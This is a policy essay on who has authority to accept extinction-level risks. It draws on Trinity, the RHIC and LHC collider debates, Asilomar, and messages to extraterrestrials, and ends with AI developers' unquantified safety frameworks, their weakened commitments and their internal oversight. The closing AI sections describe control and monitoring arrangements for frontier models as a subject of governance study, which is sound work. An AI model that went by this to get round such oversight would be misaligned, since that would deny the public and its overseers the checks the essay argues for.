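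The all-affected principle holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether that means the people a decision actually affects, those it will probably affect, or those it might possibly affect. The Trinity test did not ignite the atmosphere, and it was never likely to, so only the widest of these readings gave a farmer in Sweden a claim to be heard about that risk.

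Goodin defends that reading in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. Nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it has been made, and the decision depends partly on who was allowed to vote. To avoid this circularity, everyone whom any possible decision might affect must have a vote. Goodin accepts that this would give practically everybody in the world a vote on practically everything.

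The principle that people should have a say in the risks others impose on them is unusually easy to apply to extinction, even though it can't cover every risk. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Nobody should need the world's permission to cross a street. With an incinerator, people can argue for years about how much smoke a family must be exposed to before it gets a vote. There was no such question about atmospheric ignition, because it would have killed everyone, and physicists had described exactly how it might happen.

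A rival principle gives a say only to people who have to obey the decision. It fits existing states much better, since Swedes do not have to follow American law. But it would have given Swedes no say over an American test that might have killed them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) consider this principle sympathetically but find serious difficulties even in its best form. They suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

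Neither principle can give future people a vote. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that this is no great loss, because people now alive cannot really affect anyone who will live several generations from now. Many philosophers would disagree. He has a point about extinction, though an uncomfortable one, because no later generation would exist to be excluded. Anyone who thinks it would be a terrible loss if future people never existed needs a reason other than their right to vote.

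### Experts or citizens

Even if everyone had a right to be heard, most people in 1945 could not have followed an argument about bremsstrahlung. For this reason, the American political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons were the hardest test of democracy. In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy. He returned to the subject in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and in a lecture based on it that March in Santiago, when Chile was under military rule.

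In his lecture in *Las armas nucleares*, Dahl (1985) attacked what he called guardianship, the old idea from Plato that the people best qualified to rule should do so. Its defenders say that nuclear policy is too complicated for voters. Dahl replied that the decisions also require moral judgments about whether it can be right to risk a nuclear war, which targets are permissible, and whether surrender would ever be better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were especially good at such judgments, and he suspected that their training might even have dulled their moral sense.

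Dahl also doubted that specialists' technical knowledge was as reliable as it looked. As late as 1982, the centre that was supposed to warn of an attack on North America had no dependable emergency power supply. The officer who looked after the president's nuclear briefcase for several administrations wrote that no president could open it. If the man carrying it had collapsed on the way to the president, someone would have had to blow it open. Dahl thought ordinary people, who expect that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, often understand such systems better than specialists.

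His most interesting argument is about risk, and it uses an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first. When the researchers describe the same programmes by the number who will die, most people choose the second, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. The programmes have the same expected result, much like the separate and shared risks above, and expertise does not settle which to prefer.

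The Trinity physicists did not separate the question of whether the nitrogen in the air would burn from the question of what remaining chance of a mistake everyone should accept. Bethe was far better qualified than a voter to answer the first question, but no better qualified to answer the second.

Dahl's case for public control is weaker here, however. He argued that a self-governing people will make mistakes but can learn from them, and nobody could have learned from igniting the atmosphere. Public control also has a drawback, since informed voters might have stopped the test out of fear of something that Bethe correctly believed to be impossible. That would have been a smaller mistake than igniting the atmosphere, and a government could have reversed it later.

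Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* notes Dahl's observation that modern democracies usually combine rule by citizens with rule by the qualified. Dahl did not want voters to check the physics, but it matters whether they have delegated their authority or surrendered it. Citizens can take back authority they delegate, while under guardianship their only remedy is revolution. The Manhattan Project formally had delegated authority, through Roosevelt, but Americans did not know they had given it the power to risk their lives, so they could not take that power back.

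### At someone else's mercy

Ellsberg may be objecting less to the odds than to the relationship between the people who ran the project and everybody else. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, say that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her life at will, even if he never does. They call this condition domination, and their standard example is a slave with a kind master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, restates the idea that the slave lacks freedom no matter how much the master allows.

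Maheshwari and Nyholm apply it to risk. They begin with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family if they wanted to take part in the test. Companies had moved such tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company wronged the family even though the boy was unhurt, because it could decide how safe their street would be and they had no way to challenge it.

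In their account, a power to impose risk is dominating if its holders can use it whenever they like without answering to anybody. Compton resembles the kind master. He said he set a very strict condition on the bomb, but nobody outside the project could have held him to it. If he had relaxed it to the three in a million that Pearl Buck reported, the rest of the world could have done nothing about it. The scientists had an excellent reason to be careful, because they would have died with everyone else, but this gave other people no control over them. Maheshwari and Nyholm make a similar point about two drunk drivers who endanger each other equally, since each still has power over the other's life.

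Bethe's reassurance doesn't answer Ellsberg's objection, because a person can reasonably resent having depended on a stranger's judgement even after learning that the stranger was right.

But the argument could also rule out ordinary activities. Anyone who throws a frisbee in a park puts other visitors at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this may involve a little domination, but that the benefits of letting people play outweigh it. If so, a defender of the bomb can say that the benefit of ending the war also outweighed the domination. Elsewhere in the paper, Maheshwari and Nyholm write that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with their answer about frisbees.

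Republicans also cannot ignore the odds completely. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde describes an unfree person as subject to a *risk* of arbitrary interference, and argues that in some circumstances the probability people are justified in believing matters. If the Manhattan Project had no power to ignite the air, strictly speaking it could not dominate anyone by threatening to. The public was still at its mercy in a looser sense, because the project alone decided whether the question of ignition had been settled. Pettit is replying to a critic, Niko Kolodny, who shares much of the republican outlook but disputes the weight it gives to this kind of freedom.

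Paying the people at risk does not end domination, since a master can pay his slaves and remain their master. Maheshwari and Nyholm would let those at risk take part in the decision, object to it, and hold the risk-takers to account, with institutions that can check the risk-takers. Domination comes in degrees, so a partial check is worth having even if a complete one can't be achieved.

### What Ellsberg's objection can demand

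Giving every person a veto is too strict a requirement. A single objection would have stopped any atomic test, however small the chance of catastrophe, and would also stop a rescue effort.

A world vote is a fairer demand, but it would not produce consent either. If 51 per cent of humanity had approved the Trinity test, more than 1.1 billion people would have faced a risk that they had opposed or were too young to vote on, and a majority has no obvious right to risk a minority's lives. Many adults in 1945 lived in colonies or dictatorships with no means of holding a free vote. A vote would also have revealed the bomb, and voters would have depended on the project's physicists for their information. A vote would still have some value, because the losing side would have known about the risk and had a chance to oppose it. Häggström reasonably wants AI risk to be at the centre of election campaigns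 with well-informed voters.

The remaining option is for accountable representatives to decide on everyone's behalf. Wong does not argue for any particular political order, but reports a proposal from other writers on geoengineering that such decisions are legitimate if they are made by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No such institution existed in July 1945, when most countries had not yet ratified the United Nations Charter.

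In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren shows that ordinary democratic control falls short of consent even under an elected government. Voters can influence nuclear policy through representatives, through organisations such as parties and unions, or by taking part directly. But approving a weapons budget is not consent to using the weapons, and no country's voters include everyone whom a nuclear war would affect. Van Buuren also examines the excuse that there is no time to consult anyone, which applies at most to answering an attack, when missiles are minutes away. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on a first nuclear strike if the Soviet Union invaded Europe. The physicists had three years between Teller's question about atmospheric ignition and the test.

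Democracies usually control officials partly by punishing them afterwards. Ministers are more careful about dam safety because voters can remove them if a dam bursts. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have been left to vote, so all the control had to come before the explosion. The public's representatives needed to know about the risk, hear from physicists who had no stake in the bomb, and have the power to say no.

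Ellsberg can reasonably demand that much. It could have been done during the war, at least within the American, British and Canadian governments, without telling the enemy anything. It would still have left out most of the world, including the Swedish farmer, whose best hope was that some independent scientists or officials would take her side. Including her neutral government would probably have meant waiting until the war ended, and the danger of ignition itself was no reason to hurry in July 1945.

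## How small a chance is small enough, and who has set the figure

Representatives with the power to stop the Trinity test would still have needed an acceptable-risk threshold for ignition, meaning the highest probability of that harm at which they would let the test go ahead. Ellsberg's threshold was zero wherever zero was achievable. Scientists have named figures from two in a hundred down to one in ten billion trillion, and most of those who named one favoured the risky activity.

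### Why the answer cannot be zero

Taken literally, a ban on even a tiny chance of global disaster would stop everyone from leaving home. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who proposes a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, or one in a million trillion trillion. Häggström would not object to that, or to a new AI model with the same chance of ending civilisation. He thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. So the highest acceptable chance has to be above 10⁻³⁰.

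Someone could keep the limit at zero but apply it only to dangers for which somebody has described a mechanism, as Teller did for the atmosphere. This would still allow people to cross the street, but anyone who could think of a way an experiment might destroy the world could stop it, because nobody could prove that the chance was exactly zero.

### Compton's limit in lives

If Pearl Buck reported him correctly, Compton would have accepted a chance of about three in a million. AI Impacts knows of no other documented attempt on the project to set a limit, and works out what it meant for the people then alive:

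expected deaths = 2,300,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 6,900.

Three in a million is roughly one person's chance of dying in a parachute jump, a risk people accept for recreation. It sounds much worse when expressed as 7,000 expected deaths across the world's population. But that is still far fewer than the half a million lives the bomb might have saved, so Compton's figure is easier to defend than it looks, as long as only the living count and it does not matter who bears the risk. Most of the expected deaths would have been in countries that had little to gain from the test.

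Counting future people makes the expected death toll far larger. AI Impacts uses estimates of their possible number ranging from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁴, and even the lowest implies 30 million expected deaths at Compton's limit. The highest would make almost any risk intolerable, including Häggström's taxi manoeuvre if it endangered the whole world. That is a good reason not to decide the question by this kind of calculation alone.

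Kent notes that no controversy followed Buck's 1959 article, so the public does not seem to have minded Compton's figure. But her readers already knew that the atmosphere had not ignited, so their silence is weak evidence that they would have accepted the risk in advance.

### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999, physicists next had to defend a figure in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July, Scientific American printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who asked whether the collisions could create miniature black holes that would consume the planet.

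According to *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*, Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, began his reply by recalling how the Los Alamos physicists had ruled out atmospheric ignition. He dismissed the black holes but mentioned another speculative possibility, a particle called a strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but press inquiries still surged, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes.

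Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists thought this might make it more stable than ordinary matter. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons like any other nucleus, but a negatively charged one would attract the positive nuclei nearby, absorb them and grow. In the worst case, this would continue until the Earth had become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

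In the 1970s, physicists at Berkeley had settled a similar worry about an accelerator in an internal committee, according to *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators*. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had to respond to newspapers, so he commissioned a report for publication. He appointed four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself, according to Physics Today's *Experts dismiss doomsday scenarios for RHIC*. Jaffe announced that they had found "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

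In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued mainly from theory. A disaster required strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, those lumps to have a negative charge, and RHIC to be able to make them. They explained why each of these was unlikely. They also cited the Moon's survival as evidence, since cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been hitting it for about five billion years.

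Let *p* be the chance that a single collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Iron nuclei have collided on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies that earlier accelerators had already reached. Most strangelets made there would have been moving fast enough to break up, so the physicists assumed that one in a million survived. That leaves 10²² × *p* dangerous strangelets. The Moon still exists, so the number cannot be much more than one, and *p* cannot be much more than 10⁻²². RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the total chance of a disaster was below about

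2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

But RHIC would collide gold, and at higher energies. Natural collisions like that are much rarer, so closer comparisons give a weaker limit.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered a gap in the lunar argument. At RHIC, two beams would meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out nearly at rest and survive, while one made on the Moon would still be moving fast. The three theorists, at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars. A star that turned into strange matter would probably look like a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years.

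The table gives the resulting limits for ten years of running, with the number of deaths each would allow in a world of six billion people.

| Evidence | Highest chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
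| Moon: gold hitting iron, RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |
| Stars: quick destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Stars: slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

These figures are upper limits, so the true risk could have been zero. Jaffe and colleagues took the 2 × 10⁻¹¹ limit most seriously because they thought lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets. Their report also mentions a gap that others had found in the argument from stars. A strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before it reached a star, in which case the supernova count would not reveal the danger.

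Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent objected that their own figures do not support this conclusion. Their limit allows a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which over 500 million years adds up to one expected disaster. At that rate, the chance that the Earth would be destroyed in that time is about 63 per cent.

The Brookhaven physicists made a similar mistake. In the first version of their report, two of their limits were about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, and they wrote that these left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that they were reassured by the calculation that, if disaster at RHIC were almost certain, the Moon should have been destroyed at least ten thousand times over. But this rules out only a near-certain disaster. If the chance were one in 10,000, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

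After Kent complained, the physicists removed the phrase and wrote that they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent wrote that they had shifted their ground considerably, since they now also admitted that strangelets with unlucky properties would invalidate every limit based on natural collisions. They relied instead on the theoretical argument, which may well have been good enough. But Kent understood that the American government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

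### Kent's stricter limits

Kent asked whether the government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak. He thought the answer was obviously no. On the usual principles of risk analysis, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120. So an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of catastrophe was not enough by itself to show that the experiment was safe.

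Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. But Kent was asking only how much reassurance the limit gave, and if someone offers a limit as reassurance, it is fair to ask whether the highest risk it allows would be tolerable. De Rújula would have been right to object if Kent had predicted 120 deaths.

Kent derived his own threshold from British rules on nuclear waste. Regulators would not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that killed about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. If extinction would kill six billion people, the same limit on expected deaths allows a yearly chance of extinction of roughly 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. To include future generations, Kent then assumed that ten billion people at a time, each living for a hundred years, could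 inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That adds up to 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as are alive at once, so he lowered the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

The stricter of Kent's two limits cannot apply to every activity. If everyone alive crossed ten streets a day, and each crossing carried Häggström's 10⁻³⁰ chance of global disaster, the total would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ a year. That is within Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ but about 300,000 times his limit of 10⁻²². Kent was thinking of specific mechanisms that physicists can investigate, and he accepted that a limit would have to change if nobody could apply it consistently.

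Experimenters could seldom show that they had met a limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because the chance of model error in almost any safety argument is far greater than that. Kent answered a similar complaint by saying that physicists had hardly tried. He thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could have greatly lowered the upper bounds on RHIC's risk. He accepted that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen.

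People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser standard, the asteroid test. An asteroid large enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years, so a laboratory might claim that an artificial risk well below that makes no real difference. Kent found this unconvincing because the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse the deaths by saying they added little to the total, even though everyone now alive will probably be dead within 120 years anyway.

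Kent's most useful proposal was about procedure. He wanted people to agree on a limit before anyone calculated the risk, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. An examiner who chooses the pass mark after seeing his own son's score may be honest, but nobody has much reason to trust the result. At Brookhaven, the panel worked out that the risk could be as high as one in 10,000 and only then called this comfortable. (CERN had helped to pay for Kent's work, so an institution can evidently support its own critics.)

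Compton did rather well by this standard. By his own account, he set his condition in 1942, before he had the answer. But he had a stake in the project and set the condition in private.

### Asking a court to stop a collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which is far more powerful than RHIC, revived the fear of black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists had said that no collider could make a black hole. Around 2001, others calculated that if space has extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second. CERN answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this evaporation, and in 2004 the physicist William Unruh co-wrote a paper that described it as an open question.

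CERN then commissioned a more thorough study, which added evidence from dense stars. If tiny black holes could destroy planets, those made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still see. This argument was better because it did not require Hawking to be right. Still, the conclusion had stayed the same while the reasons for it changed twice, and the reviews had become less independent. Only one of the six members of CERN's 2003 panel worked at CERN, compared with all five members of the group that reported in 2008.

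Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the RHIC scare, sued with Luis Sancho in March 2008 to stop the LHC. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe. The plaintiffs relied on a law that requires an environmental study before any major federal action. The judge ruled that US involvement in the LHC was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and had no vote at CERN. She accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but said it belonged to the political process.

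In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal. The judges held that a speculative fear is not an injury that entitles someone to sue, and that an American ruling could not stop CERN anyway. This is sensible law, but it left Wagner with no way to pursue his objection, because the lower court had sent him to the political process and the Ninth Circuit pointed out that his government had no control over the project.

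European opponents also failed to stop the LHC. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* reports that in August 2008 the European Court of Human Rights refused, after three days, to suspend it. A German woman living in Zurich then asked German courts to make their government intervene. Germany, unlike the United States, is a member of CERN and has a vote on its council.

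The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's constitutional court, came closest to stating a threshold. It held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state has to act. If a scientific project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, science must have "practically excluded" that outcome. But the court also held that nobody has a right to protection from every conceivable risk, and that all citizens have to bear the uncertainty that always remains beyond the limits of knowledge.

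The woman lost because she was "unable to give a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen, as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The court said that even the scientists who believed in the danger claimed only that nobody had refuted their theories.

This rule is better than a limit of zero risk, because it requires a government to investigate a serious warning without allowing every warning to stop an experiment. Its weakness is that the judges left the choice between scientific opinions to the German government, which relied on the prevailing view among physicists. Bethe's calculation would probably have met the standard in 1945 if a public authority had examined it. An AI developer who puts the chance of extinction at ten per cent could hardly claim to have practically excluded it, though the ruling concerns the duties of the German state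 and does not bind American companies.

### Biologists who stopped and asked

In the 1970s, biologists faced a possible catastrophe without even a rough figure for the risk. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's team combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts, Berg planned to put the result into living *E. coli* but gave up the experiment when colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape.

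In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked biologists everywhere to halt certain experiments. Many disagreed but complied. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, with twelve invited journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume under strict precautions, but that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, then made the rules a condition of its grants.

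Berg said forty years later that the committee had thought there was probably little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". The physicists at Los Alamos were in much the same position, though they had a better theory. The biologists still stopped work, partly because they were not at war and an experiment could wait a year. In 2007 Berg concluded that they had overestimated the danger but had been right to be careful when they had no data.

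Asilomar was still mostly a meeting of scientists about their own work. The public had more power in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments the new rules allowed. In the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists argued on both sides. The city council asked for a halt to these experiments, and the city set up a review board of residents from outside the field, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer who had once been mayor.

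The board spent months questioning experts. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research, with some precautions beyond the national ones, and the council soon turned this advice into law.

The members of the Cambridge board could have recommended a ban and chose not to. Their choice is good evidence against the fear, often held by people who defend leaving such decisions to experts, that a frightened public would forbid anything it did not understand. The members asked what could go wrong, how the laboratory would prevent it and who would check, and they did not need a probability.

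Cambridge is only one city, though, and it had a famous university to consider. The board also represented only Cambridge, although an escaped germ would not have stopped at the city boundary. A similar board for the United States could have examined atmospheric ignition, but it would not have represented the Swedish farmer, just as the Cambridge board did not represent people in Boston.

### Messages to extraterrestrials

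Nobody represents the whole world on whether to send messages into space. Astronomers have long listened for signals from other civilisations. Around 2005 some became enthusiastic about transmitting deliberately, and colleagues worried that this might attract somebody hostile. Supporters replied that an advanced civilisation could probably detect Earth's radio signals already. Neither side could put a probability on the danger, because it depends on whether other civilisations exist and what they intend.

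The science fiction writer David Brin called for a conference and complained that supporters of transmitting were not even consulting their colleagues. He considered going to journalists but preferred to keep the argument within the field, partly to protect the field's reputation. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a rule that an international body "broadly representative of Humankind" should decide whether to transmit. The academy never adopted it. When the committee revised its principles in 2010, it asked astronomers to consult such a body before replying to a signal, but still did not address sending one first.

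In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. One signatory was Elon Musk, who later founded xAI. Someone sent another message in 2017, and AI Impacts found the dispute still unresolved in late 2023.

Asking outsiders achieves little if nobody has to wait for their answer. The biologists' pause worked because nearly everyone in the field complied and a government agency could then withhold funding from anyone who did not. The critics of transmitting had no such help. Anyone with access to a powerful transmitter could act alone, so the decision was effectively made by whoever was least worried.

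### The Faust parameter

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He put his own at two per cent, and would not consider a lower risk a good enough reason to stop developing AI. Physicists have used much lower figures.

| Who | Activity | Chance they called acceptable or safe | Expected deaths at that chance |
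|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | First atomic bomb | 3 in a million | 6,900 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, first version | RHIC, ten years | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Dar and colleagues | RHIC, ten years | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Kent, counting people now alive | Experiments, per year | Well below 10⁻¹⁵ | Well below 0.000006 |
| Kent, counting future people | Experiments, per year | Well below 10⁻²² | Well below 0.00001 |
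| Aaronson | AI development | 2 in 100 | 160 million |

Aaronson had two reasons for accepting so much more risk. According to Häggström, Aaronson argued that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that AI might save people from them. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that his limit "might be as high as" two per cent if humanity would also learn the answers to its greatest questions.

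The argument that AI would reduce other dangers holds only if those dangers are large. Suppose they carry a 10 per cent chance of extinction and that AI, if it goes well, would halve it. Building AI at a 2 per cent risk of extinction then reduces the total from 10 per cent to 6.9. If the other dangers come to only 3 per cent, building AI at the same risk raises the total to about 3.5. Asteroids add only about one in a million per century, so nearly all the danger that AI would have to remove is human-made, such as nuclear war. Nobody can estimate these human-made dangers much more reliably than the risk from AI.

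Wanting answers to the greatest questions is a weaker reason for accepting the risk, because people differ so much in how curious they are. A mathematician might accept a two per cent chance of death to see such questions settled, while his neighbour might refuse because she wants to see her children grow up. Aaronson treats the limit as a matter of individual judgement, but everyone has to live with the same risk, so somebody must still decide whose limit applies. If each developer uses its own, everyone is exposed to the risk accepted by the developer with the highest limit.

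Häggström says only that his own figure is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying the Faust parameter to each new model separately. If a two per cent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek model. If the risks are independent, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 such releases.

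The risks of nuclear tests would not have added up in this way, because the laws of physics were the same every time and the first explosion showed that others like it were safe. If each of the more than 500 nuclear devices exploded in the atmosphere had carried a separate risk equal to Compton's limit, the total would have been about 0.15 per cent. A safe AI model does not show in the same way that the next one will be safe, because each new model is usually more capable than the last.

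Aaronson applied his limit to AI development as a whole, which avoids the problem but makes the limit much stricter for any one model. If 35 equally dangerous releases are to carry a total risk of no more than two per cent, the risk from each must be no more than about one in 1,700, or about one in 5,000 if there are a hundred releases. A company cannot keep the total within the limit by itself, even with a good safety framework, because its competitors' releases count towards the same two per cent.

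## What authority AI developers have today, and what the public says

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide for themselves how much risk their models may carry. Each has a safety framework, but none has published an acceptable-risk threshold as a probability. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with a safety framework in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

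### Limits without a number

The frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has one for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. For example, if more computing power and better methods would normally multiply the effective scale of models by nine in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic thinks a developer past that point should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but the policy doesn't define "unlikely".

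A town might similarly require sprinklers in any warehouse that holds more than a thousand litres of petrol. An inspector can check that rule easily, but nobody can tell from it what chance of fire the town has accepted.

OpenAI comes a little closer to setting a threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, includes a "systemic risk acceptance determination", in which the company considers how likely and how large a harm is and decides whether to accept the risk that remains after its precautions. OpenAI will not release a model if this risk is above "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure for those levels. It counts as severe any incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage, so "acceptable levels" applies to everything from an industrial accident that kills just over 50 people to human extinction, which would kill about 160 million times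 as many.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whether Google accepts a risk of misuse depends partly on what other publicly available models can already do. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google probably adds little risk. Google also wants its precautions to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

Nobody can calculate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, which gives the companies a reasonable excuse for not naming a number, but they could set a limit without knowing the risk. Compton set his condition on the bomb before Bethe had an answer, and Scott Aaronson named two per cent without knowing the actual risk. If Anthropic announced that it would accept no more than one per cent, people could compare that with the ten per cent that Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, gives for AI development worldwide,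 and ask how much of that risk was Anthropic's.

The companies have also loosened their commitments as competition has grown. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. It now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the most careless ones would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic can now signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high and still go ahead.

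OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier. According to Fortune (2025), it had ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but then said it would consider releasing one with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI is now revising its rules again after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

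Adrian Kent wanted people to set the limit on a dangerous experiment before anyone knew the result, but OpenAI is rewriting its limit just as a model approaches it. The new version may well be stricter, though OpenAI could equally have made it weaker. OpenAI has added monitoring that uses about 20 per cent more computing power, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards.

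### Who decides inside the companies

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of a risk is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust is a group of people without shares in the company who choose some of its directors. This rule is sensible because that argument is the easiest to abuse. But the trustees do not represent the public, which did not choose them and cannot remove them.

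Anthropic also invites outsiders to review its risk reports. It must do so only if the trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost all of the report. They receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment in public. Anthropic may have made its decision before they comment, and they cannot overrule it.

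The people who make these judgments admit that the judgments are difficult. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That subjectivity is a good reason to want a second opinion from somebody with the power to act on it. Anthropic seems to agree, since it writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

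OpenAI's arrangement is similar. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's senior staff recommends safeguards, its leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. In November OpenAI brought in staff from four outside organisations, including METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their job as independently evaluating the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will learn far more about these than anyone outside the Manhattan Project learned about ignition, but OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to release a model.

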